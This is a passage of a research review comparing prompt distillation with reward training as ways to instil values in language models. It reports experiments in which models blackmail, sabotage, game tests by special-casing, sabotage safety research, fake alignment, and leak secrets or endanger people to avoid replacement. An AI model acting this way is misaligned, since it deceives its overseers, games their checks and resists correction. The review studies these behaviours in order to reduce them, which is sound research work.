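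Two of the transcripts show what the instruction changed. In one, written with the instruction, the assistant had a chance to alter performance data. It called this falsification of records, described itself as "explicitly opposed to deception" and planned to challenge the unfair metric through proper channels. The deleted instruction had told Claude that it was "deeply opposed to deception", so the student was learning to describe itself much as the prompt had described Claude. The other transcript was written without the instruction. In it, an assistant that assessed damage to ships could have sabotaged a competitor, but it spent most of its answer on its goals and dismissed sabotage in one sentence.

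The filter left only good conduct in both datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% can't come from how often the examples showed the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning, but there are two other possible causes. One is that the instruction asked for a particular way of refusing the bait, which was to object openly and defer to humans. The other is that the filter may have changed the mix of scenarios. Without the instruction, Claude probably failed more often in the most tempting scenarios, so the filter would have removed more of them and left easier examples. Training on the prompted transcripts with the explanations cut out would help separate these possibilities, but Kutasov and colleagues did not report such a test.

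### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test can improve the test result without fixing the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. An automated response had once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of that accident, and suggests ways to speed up human approval instead.

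This dataset contained 3 million tokens and no situations in which the assistant itself could do harm, but it worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice also had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on either size of honeypot dataset.

To generate the advice, Claude first wrote scenarios based on sections of its constitution and improved them. It then answered each scenario under an added system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Kutasov and colleagues tested these stages by leaving them out.

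| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, filtered, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of transcripts, written with the best added prompt | about 3% |
| A larger set written with the added prompt, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, all stages, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, scenarios not improved | 2% |
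| Advice, answers not rewritten | 19% |

The last row is a problem for the simplest version of the view. Those answers also came from a model with constitution-based instructions in its prompt, so training on them was ordinary prompt distillation, yet it barely improved on no training. The rewriting stage is also a form of prompt distillation, since the principles are in the writer's context but not the student's. But in that stage the writer had to compare a finished answer with a specific passage and correct it. A teacher may not apply a principle just because it is in the prompt, and the student can learn only from the teacher's answers.

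Evidence from released models is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained directly on synthetic honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues say that in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypot data. The two models differ in many other ways, so the data may not explain the difference in behaviour. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog found new kinds of misconduct in simulated deployments, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

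### Rewarding the reasons

The 15% and 3% figures come from two sets of SFT examples, so comparing them can't show that distillation teaches principles better than reward does. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of these experiments because it was faster. They say they have also used the same scenarios in reward training "with appropriately aligned rewards with similar effects", but give no figures. This is the only direct comparison of the two methods in their study, and it suggests that the content of the training matters more than the method.

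A reward can favour good reasons if the grader scores them. In the sabotage example, a grader might give half a mark for leaving the rival alone and a full mark for also explaining why. The seven good answers would then no longer tie. The written marking criteria in OpenAI's beneficial-trait study worked in a similar way. In all of Kutasov and colleagues' datasets, the reasons appeared in the answer rather than in a private chain of thought, so a grader could have scored them.

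However, the teacher must produce good reasons and the grader must recognize them. Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering the honeypot transcripts with the preference model that supplied rewards in Claude's ordinary training. The resulting model did worse than the one trained on the judge's selection. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was bad at assessing how an AI should behave in such scenarios.

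Reward training can be made to transfer better without adding reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Sonnet 4 by rewarding harmless answers to harmful requests. In some runs, they added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Those runs improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, where the model acts on its own with tools. The users' requests were the same in all runs, so the faster improvement came from the wider range of settings.

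### Unwanted prompts leak through filtered data

If a prompt's reasons pass into the training data, a bad prompt should leave traces there too, even after filtering removes all the bad actions. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which expected a wrong answer. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for that case.

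Azarbal and colleagues gave a model a system prompt with instructions to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and the model special-cased its answers 28% of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, kept only the honest ones and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it special-cased its answers significantly more often than before training. When they trained on honest answers but kept the system prompt, it special-cased less often.

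The likely cause is the reasoning before the code. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a program to find the smallest of three numbers. It noticed the faulty test, considered adding a condition to work around it and then wrote a correct program. The student learned from all of those tokens, including the ones about working around the test.

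Another possibility is that the text carried hidden statistical patterns that affect only copies of the model that wrote it. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Reward hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often from the start. Still, every model hacked more than it did after training with the prompt left in, so hidden patterns can't explain the whole effect. The experiment covered only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and it did not include training on the code without the reasoning.

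This result agrees with the honeypot result, even though it came from a different company's model and a prompt that encouraged bad conduct. That strengthens the case that a student learns more than its teacher's actions. The result also shows that a dataset can pass a filter based on outcomes and still make a model worse.

### Reading an update before training

The problem would have been obvious to anyone who read that system prompt, but easy to miss in the filtered examples. This is a point in favour of treating a prompt as a readable update. Some researchers propose replacing much of reward training with a search for prompts. A program looks for a prompt that earns a high score on a task, using the same scoring as reward training would. People then read the prompt, remove anything objectionable and distil the rest into the weights. The search may still find ways to cheat, but they will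 appear in the prompt as text that people can read.

Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested the first step. On three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, they used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a system prompt to increase the score of the model that receives it. One task rewarded agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of trusting users, but not with those of sceptical users. The resulting prompt explicitly told the model to check the user's history, debunk the idea if the user tends to verify advice, and endorse it if the user tends to follow advice blindly. Models trained on the same reward very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were treating the two groups differently.

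Across all three tasks, most prompts that produced frequent cheating described the cheating. They described it more reliably than did the reasoning of reward-trained models that cheated about as often. Deleting the descriptions generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the real task, but in a few cases, remaining phrases that looked harmless still produced some cheating. A prompt may also omit a form of cheating that the model already does without being told to.

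In two of the three tasks, no prompt achieved as much reward as reward training did. Distilling such a prompt would preserve the shortfall, since the student copies the prompted model. Showing GEPA examples from a reward-trained model closed part of the gap. Biddulph and colleagues did not distill the prompts, so they did not test whether a student would learn only what the text describes. The leakage experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. There, the model was prompted to special-case only when a test was wrong, and the student picked up a habit from examples that contained no special-casing.

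### What reward can teach by accident

Reward training has the opposite problem, because nobody writes down what the model will learn. In the best-known case, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned, although the training had never rewarded these other behaviours. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes and replicates the experiment.

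Inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the system prompt during training to describe the cheating as acceptable, prevented most of the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny used the same approach with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems that had incorrect tests. One version of their prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Of these models, those trained without the sentence had become more deceptive and more willing to help with harmful requests, while those trained with it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

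The two conditions had the same reward and the same cheating, and differed only in what the model was told the cheating meant. This is good evidence that a score alone does not determine what a model learns. But the prompt was combined with reward training, so the experiment is not evidence for distillation over reward.

Models that learn to cheat do not always become more broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models consistently learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting gave no measurable benefit in that replication. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also trained their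 models on synthetic documents before the reward stage, which may have contributed to the misconduct, though Jose and Stastny found that misconduct spread without that step.

Copying can cause the same problem. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues used SFT on examples of cheating at low-stakes tasks, and some of their models became misaligned more broadly. Wang (2026) found that a model can learn reward hacking from SFT even when only a small fraction of the examples contain it. A student that learns from a prompted teacher that cheats would therefore be at risk. But the teacher passes on only what it already does when prompted, whereas reward training reinforces whatever scores well and can find a trick that its developers never imagined.

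Reward can also shape a model in less dramatic ways. OpenAI examined versions of its o3 model saved at different points in a reward-training run that included no safety training. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach each version that a grader preferred one coding style and that users or developers preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones, while their deference to other authorities changed little. Nobody had intended to teach this, and there was no written instruction that a reviewer could have read beforehand.

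### Training on documents about principles

Anthropic also teaches principles without prompt distillation, by training models to predict stories, blog posts and other documents that describe an AI's character from the outside. Askell and colleagues' counting example showed that training on a prompt's text mainly teaches a model to produce similar text. Documents about an AI can still affect how a model behaves if they change its predictions about the character it plays in conversation.

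Kutasov and colleagues think that these expectations caused much of the original misconduct. On a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Misconduct was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name was not the only cause. They suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way fiction about AI often goes. If so, a principle learned as a fact about Claude may influence the model less when it plays another character. Kutasov and colleagues did not report how the models trained on advice behaved under other names.

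Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents into questions and answers and trained other models on those. The models trained on documents were better at recalling the constitution and avoiding false claims about it, but their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

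Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to answer open-ended questions better and to blackmail less, which is evidence against the concern that a model might recite the constitution without acting on it. But the models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This gap remained after training on high-quality conversations and was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. At least some of what the model has learned about Claude's principles therefore remains knowledge about someone else.

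To find out whether the improvements last, Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model further reward training. One had only generic SFT. The other three had document training, followed by generic SFT in one, conversations about harmlessness in another, and conversations about the model's values in the third. Anthropic reports that the better-behaved versions kept their lead throughout the run. But the rewards targeted harmlessness, so they encouraged the same behaviour as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged it. All three versions with added principles had document training, so the result does not show how long behaviour distilled from a prompt would last without it.

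Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly how stated reasons can change what a model learns from examples. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning for conversation, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

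They also tested whether agents would leak company secrets or endanger an employee to avoid replacement. Midtraining on a specification that discussed self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone came close to these rates. The strongest fine-tuning without midtraining used answers with written reasoning and left misconduct at 48% and 14%, respectively. It followed the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model writes reasoned answers with a safety specification in its prompt, then trains on those answers without the specification. This is prompt distillation, so the result suggests that training on documents can add something to it. With enough examples, though, this fine-tuning alone matched the two-stage approach on Qwen3-32B, and both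 brought misconduct close to zero.

Li and colleagues also compared reasons with rules. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third was as long as the second but added more detailed rules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct, but their effects differed more on one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the basic rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because the training data was the same size in each case, this is the best-controlled evidence that reasons help, though it comes from document training and the extra rules helped too.

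OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much weaker effects. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses a good action over a bad one, and the documents include its reasons. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI chooses badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had SFT and reward training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

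On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs first and the one trained on documents about bad AIs last. In more realistic conversations, these two models mostly behaved alike, and did as well as or better than the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

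The OpenAI documents described isolated choices by fictional AIs, whereas Anthropic's explained a whole character the model would play. OpenAI also left out conversations showing how to apply the principles, and Li and colleagues had found that documents without such conversations helped agents little. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but no study has varied them one at a time. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Khursheed and colleagues (2026) in which documents added nothing to SFT on constitution-based conversations.

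In a harder test, Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could protect a model from later rewards that encourage cheating. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training, the same idea that had worked as an inoculation prompt. After being trained on them, the model expressed approval of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But once it had learned to cheat through reward training, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its four training runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

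The method did work for an idea the model had no prior view about. Documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, made the model give more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can more easily create a new association than replace the existing one between cheating and bad character. They used one model, one set of tasks and about 200 million tokens of documents, which is probably far less than companies use. They did not test whether distilling the inoculation prompt into the model before reward training would have protected it any better.

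## The view that the two methods differ less than they seem

Some researchers regard prompt distillation and reward training as two versions of one procedure. Both start from a model's existing probabilities and make some answers more likely and others less likely. Zhu (2026), in *Thoughts on RL and ICL*, a short blog post, concludes that "everything is about distillation", from a reward model in one case and from a text in the other. If this is right, when one method generalizes better in an experiment, the cause is probably some other difference, such as who wrote the training text or what information the feedback contained.

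### Turning a prompt into a reward

For reward training with a drift penalty, the link is a matter of algebra. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a question. Training looks for new probabilities p that maximize

average reward under p − b · KL(p, p₀)

where b is the weight of the penalty, written β in the earlier description of GRPO. The derivation has four steps:

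1. Multiply each starting probability by exp(reward/b), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. Call the result p*.
2. Rewrite the objective in terms of p*. It becomes b · ln Z − b · KL(p, p*). Training can't change ln Z, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when p equals p*. So p* is the optimum.
3. Choose a particular reward: b · ln(prompted probability / starting probability). Then exp(reward/b) is simply the ratio of the two probabilities.
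4. Multiplying the starting probability by that ratio gives the prompted probability. The optimum is the prompted model.

In step 2, reward training already resembles distillation, because it minimizes the reverse KL between the student and p*, a teacher that nobody has built. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) describes training on human preferences in this way.

The refusal example works out as follows:

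| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prompted probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | +1.50b | −2.08b |
| exp(reward/b) | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Starting probability × exp(reward/b) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The odds of refusing rise from 0.25 to 9, a factor of 36, so the gap between the two rewards is ln 36, or 3.58, in units of b. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to both rewards changes only Z. A grader that gives 1 for refusing and 0 for complying would therefore produce the same model as the prompt if b were 1/3.58, or about 0.28. With b at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal model for the same grader complies about once in 18 billion attempts.

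*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result starting from distillation. It shows that on-policy distillation is reward training with b fixed at 1. The student's marks of +1.50 and −2.08 in the earlier on-policy example are the rewards in the table when b is 1.

Ordinary distillation thus gives the reward and the penalty equal weight. Yang and colleagues added a factor, λ, to change the balance. In the refusal example, λ = 0.5 would give a refusal rate of 0.6, halfway between the two models on a log-odds scale, and λ = 2 would give 0.997, well above the teacher's rate. They tested this with teachers that were copies of the student, each trained with reward to specialize in mathematics or coding. With λ above 1, a single student outperformed all of its teachers.

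They didn't try it with a prompted teacher, where it might have unwanted effects, because the log ratio includes everything the prompt changes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, distilled teachers that had a worked example or a passage of text in their prompts. Their students sometimes opened answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had received no text. A larger λ would also strengthen the reward for such phrases. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed them by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss.

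### What the derivation assumes

The teacher has to be a frozen copy of the starting model. In *Behavioral Traits*, as in most of the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher slowly follows the student instead, so the reward changes during training. Suppose the student has reached a refusal rate of 0.9. If the developer gives the prompt to this new model and the prompt again multiplies the odds of refusal by 36, the new target is 0.997, the same overshoot as with λ = 2.

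*An RL View of OPD* (2026) points out that both models must also give every relevant answer a nonzero probability, because otherwise the log ratio is undefined. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. But if the starting model gives an answer once in a billion attempts, that answer will almost certainly never appear when training on the student's own attempts, whatever reward it would earn.

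The student must be able to match the teacher without seeing the prompt. It can plausibly do this when the instruction is fixed, because it can learn to act as if the instruction were always present. It can't when the teacher receives different information each time and the student can't infer that information from the question. For example, a teacher that is told how a coin landed can always call it correctly, but a student copying that teacher can only learn to say heads half the time. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that forward KL leads such a student to the average of the teacher's distributions. *PAST* (2026) proves that even a teacher that always succeeds may leave the student unchanged.

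Finally, training must include a drift penalty and run long enough to reach the optimum. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, note that most current reward-training recipes set the penalty to zero. With a penalty of 0.04 or more, their small transformers ended up very close to the predicted optimum under GRPO and other algorithms. But when they trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using GRPO with a penalty of 0.04, its preferences among equally rewarded answers overshot their predicted values and took up to 10,000 steps to return to them, much longer than many training runs last.

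Even when all these conditions hold, the implied reward may not be the one the developer wants, because the algebra works for any prompt, including a bad one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose the right call to a software tool. It succeeded in 42% of cases without a worked example and in 100% with one. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original model than one trained by SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. This closeness matters because reward training with a penalty should find the high-scoring model nearest to the starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL, although the proof uses reverse KL.

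### The same score from different models

The derivation gives a separate target for each question, and training applies these targets only to the training questions. If the prompt raises refusals on questions about weapons from 0.2 to 0.9, both methods can reach 0.9 there. Neither target determines what the student does with a question about medicines, since many settings of the weights give the same probabilities on the weapons questions. The equivalence therefore removes one reason to expect distilled and rewarded behaviour to generalize differently, but it can't establish whether they do.

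Two models can also differ on the training questions while earning the same score. Suppose the starting model refuses curtly with probability 0.15, refuses with reasons with probability 0.05, and otherwise complies. Training it with a reward for refusing until it refuses with probability 0.9 keeps the three-to-one ratio, so the two probabilities become 0.675 and 0.225. Distilling a prompt that asks the model to refuse and explain why might instead give 0.1 and 0.8. Both models refuse with probability 0.9, so they would score the same on a test that counts refusals.

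Li, Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of this kind. They trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by a process with two hidden variables. The reward depended only on the first variable, and several answers were always equally correct. Before training on the reward, the models' choice among those answers depended on the second variable. Reward training with b = 1 left this dependence unchanged. SFT reached the same reward but reduced the dependence to 15% of its original level, although the network still contained information about the second variable. The SFT examples came from a demonstrator whose choices ignored that variable. Examples from a prompted copy of the model would probably have preserved more of the original preferences, but the researchers didn't test this.

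Reward training without a penalty doesn't give this protection either. In the small transformers, the models settled on one answer from each group of equally rewarded answers, whatever the sequence. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, training made existing preferences ten to twenty times as strong, measured in log-odds. Leaving out the penalty can therefore change a model's behaviour about as much as switching methods.

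Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) compared the two methods directly in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs, using either GRPO or self-distillation, in which a teacher model has one of the student's correct answers in its prompt and scores the student's other attempts. GRPO gives all correct paths the same reward, while the teacher gives higher scores to paths that resemble the one in its prompt. That path is usually a common one, so common paths become more common.

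On larger graphs, the distilled model had the best score on a single attempt, but further attempts rarely solved additional problems. It failed completely on graphs with a missing link, where the usual easy routes to one of the targets no longer worked. Distillation from a prompted teacher did generalize differently from training on a reward here, but the prompt contained a sample answer. An instruction such as "admit uncertainty" does not specify a particular route, so it may not narrow the model's choices in the same way.

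The route to the optimum can matter too, because training usually stops before reaching it. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proves that a small step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward. For example, a student might start attempting long proofs, as its teacher does, before it can finish them. An update that follows the reward itself moves the student in a direction that increases reward from its current position.

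### States, not tokens

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, proposes that training methods give different results because of the texts on which the model trains, more than because of the objective. In this account, a state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the next token is an action taken in that state. Reward training and on-policy distillation both use the student's own states, so on-policy distillation is closer to reward training than to SFT, even though, like SFT, it learns from examples or probabilities rather than scores.

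This may explain why a student might outperform a poor teacher. A teacher may do badly because it often gets the first steps wrong, even though it could continue well from a good start. A student that generates its own attempts can use the teacher's guidance on later steps without making the same early mistakes.

Nie tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the training task and the TruthfulQA and MMLU benchmarks to measure how much the model forgot. Nie ran SFT once gently and once deliberately too aggressively, then used both resulting models as teachers for on-policy distillation.

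| Training (scores in %) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Gentle SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| On-policy distillation from the gentle model | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| Reward training | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student of the damaged teacher beat that teacher on all three benchmarks. But on TruthfulQA and MMLU it scored between the teacher and the untrained model, as one would expect if it had moved only part of the way towards a bad teacher. It beat both only on GSM8K, where it scored 1.8 points above the untrained model. With the gentle model as teacher, on-policy distillation had no advantage over the SFT that produced the teacher. The intensity of training explains much of the table without any appeal to states.

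Another of Nie's results counts against a strong reading of the account. In the successful runs, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text and the student learned from those. When the student instead learned only to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, it scored 4.0% on GSM8K. The student supplied the states in both versions, so the form of the feedback made a large difference. Nie argues that states and feedback interact, and the evidence supports that claim better than it supports the paper's title. The study covers one small model and one training task, and no teacher had a special prompt. Larger experiments on whether models should train on their own text give a better test.

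### What a prompt cannot supply

The derivation takes the reward as given, but the two methods differ most in where their training signal comes from. A prompted teacher's probabilities come from its weights and the prompt, while a test result or a person's judgement can add information that is in neither. If a model writes a program with a bug it can't detect, telling it to be careful may not help, but running the program will reveal the bug. Every reward corresponds to some ideal teacher, p*, but there may be no prompt that turns the model into that teacher.

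Biddulph and colleagues failed to find prompts that matched reward training on two of their three tasks, which fits this argument. The limits that Shenfeld and colleagues found fit it too. On science questions, their method did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which made little use of the examples in its prompt. It beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. They also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first. They describe their method as a complement to reward training, for cases where developers have examples but no reward.

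*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found a similar limit when larger models taught smaller ones on-policy. Distillation made the students more reliable on a single attempt, but when they were allowed many attempts, they never did better than before training. Most of the improvement came from problems they could already sometimes solve.

Reward training is also limited, because it can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so it can't teach "I don't know" to a model that never says it. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, demonstrated this limit with a game in which a model presses three coloured buttons and scores a point only for one secret sequence out of 18. When the secret was green-blue-red, a sequence the model already favoured, GRPO raised its success rate from 60% to 100% in eight updates. When the secret was red-red-green,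 all 256 attempts in a group failed, and the model learned nothing. An ideal player with a record of its failed attempts would need at most 18 tries, because it would never repeat one.

### Putting results into the prompt

Gou and colleagues used such records to overcome the teacher's limit. In their method, Experience Distillation, a model attempts a task several times and keeps a record of its actions, the test results or game scores, and the outcome. The teacher receives a cleaned-up version of this record, including the outcome, and writes what it would do next at each point in the attempts. The student then learns to take those actions without seeing the record. This stage needs no further attempts at the task because the teacher's actions are never carried out.

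One study compared prompt distillation with reward training on 749 software repair tasks and six text adventure games. The reward training used PPO for the repairs and GRPO for the games.

| | Repairs solved on one attempt | Average game score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Original model with the record in its prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| SFT on the record itself | 8.0% | 17.8 |
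| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Reward training, best result | 17.7% | 29.9 |

Experience Distillation kept 64.8% of the gain from the record on repairs and 93.4% on games. SFT on the record kept almost none of that gain, much as one would expect from Askell and colleagues' counting example. Experience Distillation also used 9.6 times fewer attempts than PPO (about 53 per task compared with 505) and 57.2 times fewer than GRPO.

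The GRPO figure somewhat overstates distillation's advantage. The best GRPO score came after 240 attempts per game, but Gou and colleagues counted all 448 in the run. Counting only the attempts up to the best score would reduce the ratio to about 31. PPO reached its best score at the last checkpoint, so more training might have improved it. Experience Distillation also saves attempts by using computation elsewhere. On the repair tasks, it kept 31.8% of the gain with the smallest amount of teacher-written text and 64.8% with sixteen times as much.

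The choice of tasks also helped Experience Distillation. Gou and colleagues kept only records that ended in an accepted repair after at least one failure, so the teacher had a working solution available. The method can therefore succeed partly by memorizing solutions. On 494 new repair tasks, the distilled model solved 8.8% in one attempt, compared with 4.6% for the original. This gain of about four percentage points was much smaller than the 46-point gain on the training tasks. It was about the same for code repositories that had appeared in training and for new ones, so the model did learn something general. Gou and colleagues give no result for the PPO model on the new tasks, so the study compares how efficiently the two methods learn but doesn't show which generalizes better.

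Having the same optimum did not guarantee similar results here either. On two games, an on-policy version of the method kept less than 10% of the gain, while the standard version kept more than 96%.

The teacher's limit can also change. In another experiment, Gou and colleagues repeated the cycle, letting each newly distilled model make four fresh attempts at every game and learn from the new records. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 over five cycles. This repeated procedure had much in common with reward training, since the model acted, received scores and changed its behaviour in response, though the scores affected it through a prompt. The limit therefore applies most strongly to a prompt that a developer writes once and never revises. For a trait such as honesty, the equivalent would be showing the teacher its earlier answers along with people's judgements of them, but Gou and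 colleagues tested only tasks that a program could score.

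## Whether the model trains on its own outputs

Experiments in which reward training generalizes better, such as Chu and colleagues' card-game and street-navigation tasks, usually change both the feedback and the source of the training text. If the advantage comes from the feedback, prompt distillation can't share it. If it comes from training on the model's own outputs, on-policy prompt distillation should generalize about as well as reward training, and off-policy distillation should do worse than either.

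Three comparisons of training methods suggest that it matters whether a model trains on its own outputs, though none of them used a prompted teacher. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares two methods that trained on the model's own outputs with two that used fixed data. The first two were GRPO and a simpler method that used only the model's correct answers. One of the fixed-data methods also used wrong answers from another model as examples of what to avoid. All four could reach the same performance on the new task, but training on the model's own outputs kept the model closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In these experiments, that distance predicted how much the model forgot.

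The model also has to train on outputs it generated recently. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote before training began caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers each round caused little or none. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason more briefly, using their own correct answers of up to 3,500 tokens. Generating these answers at every step worked better than generating them in seven large batches with the same filter. Prompt distillation usually collects all the teacher's answers before training starts, so it resembles the worse condition in both papers.

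Song and Zheng trace the case for on-policy training to DAgger, a 2011 method for learning from an expert's demonstrations. They also estimate how mistakes accumulate without on-policy training in the worst case. If a learner copies the expert with a small error rate ε in situations the expert would reach, its additional error compared with the expert over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple that error. On-policy guidance improves this worst case if the expert knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes.

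### Distilling medical and safety prompts

Ye and colleagues compared on-policy with off-policy prompt distillation but did not train a model with reward. They used two system prompts that earlier researchers had optimized, one for medical questions and one for a safety task, classifying messages from hate-speech datasets. The teacher was a frozen model the same size as the student. Each student trained for 50 steps of 128 questions, then answered 500 test questions without the prompt.

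| Accuracy (%) | No prompt, untrained | Prompt shown, untrained | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
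| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy distillation scored 1.1 to 5.3 points higher than off-policy distillation in five of the six rows. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the consistency across rows is better evidence than any single gap. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B on safety. The prompt made a very large difference there, but off-policy training improved the score by even more, and on-policy training did no better. Classifying a message may take only a few tokens, which would leave little room for mistakes to accumulate.

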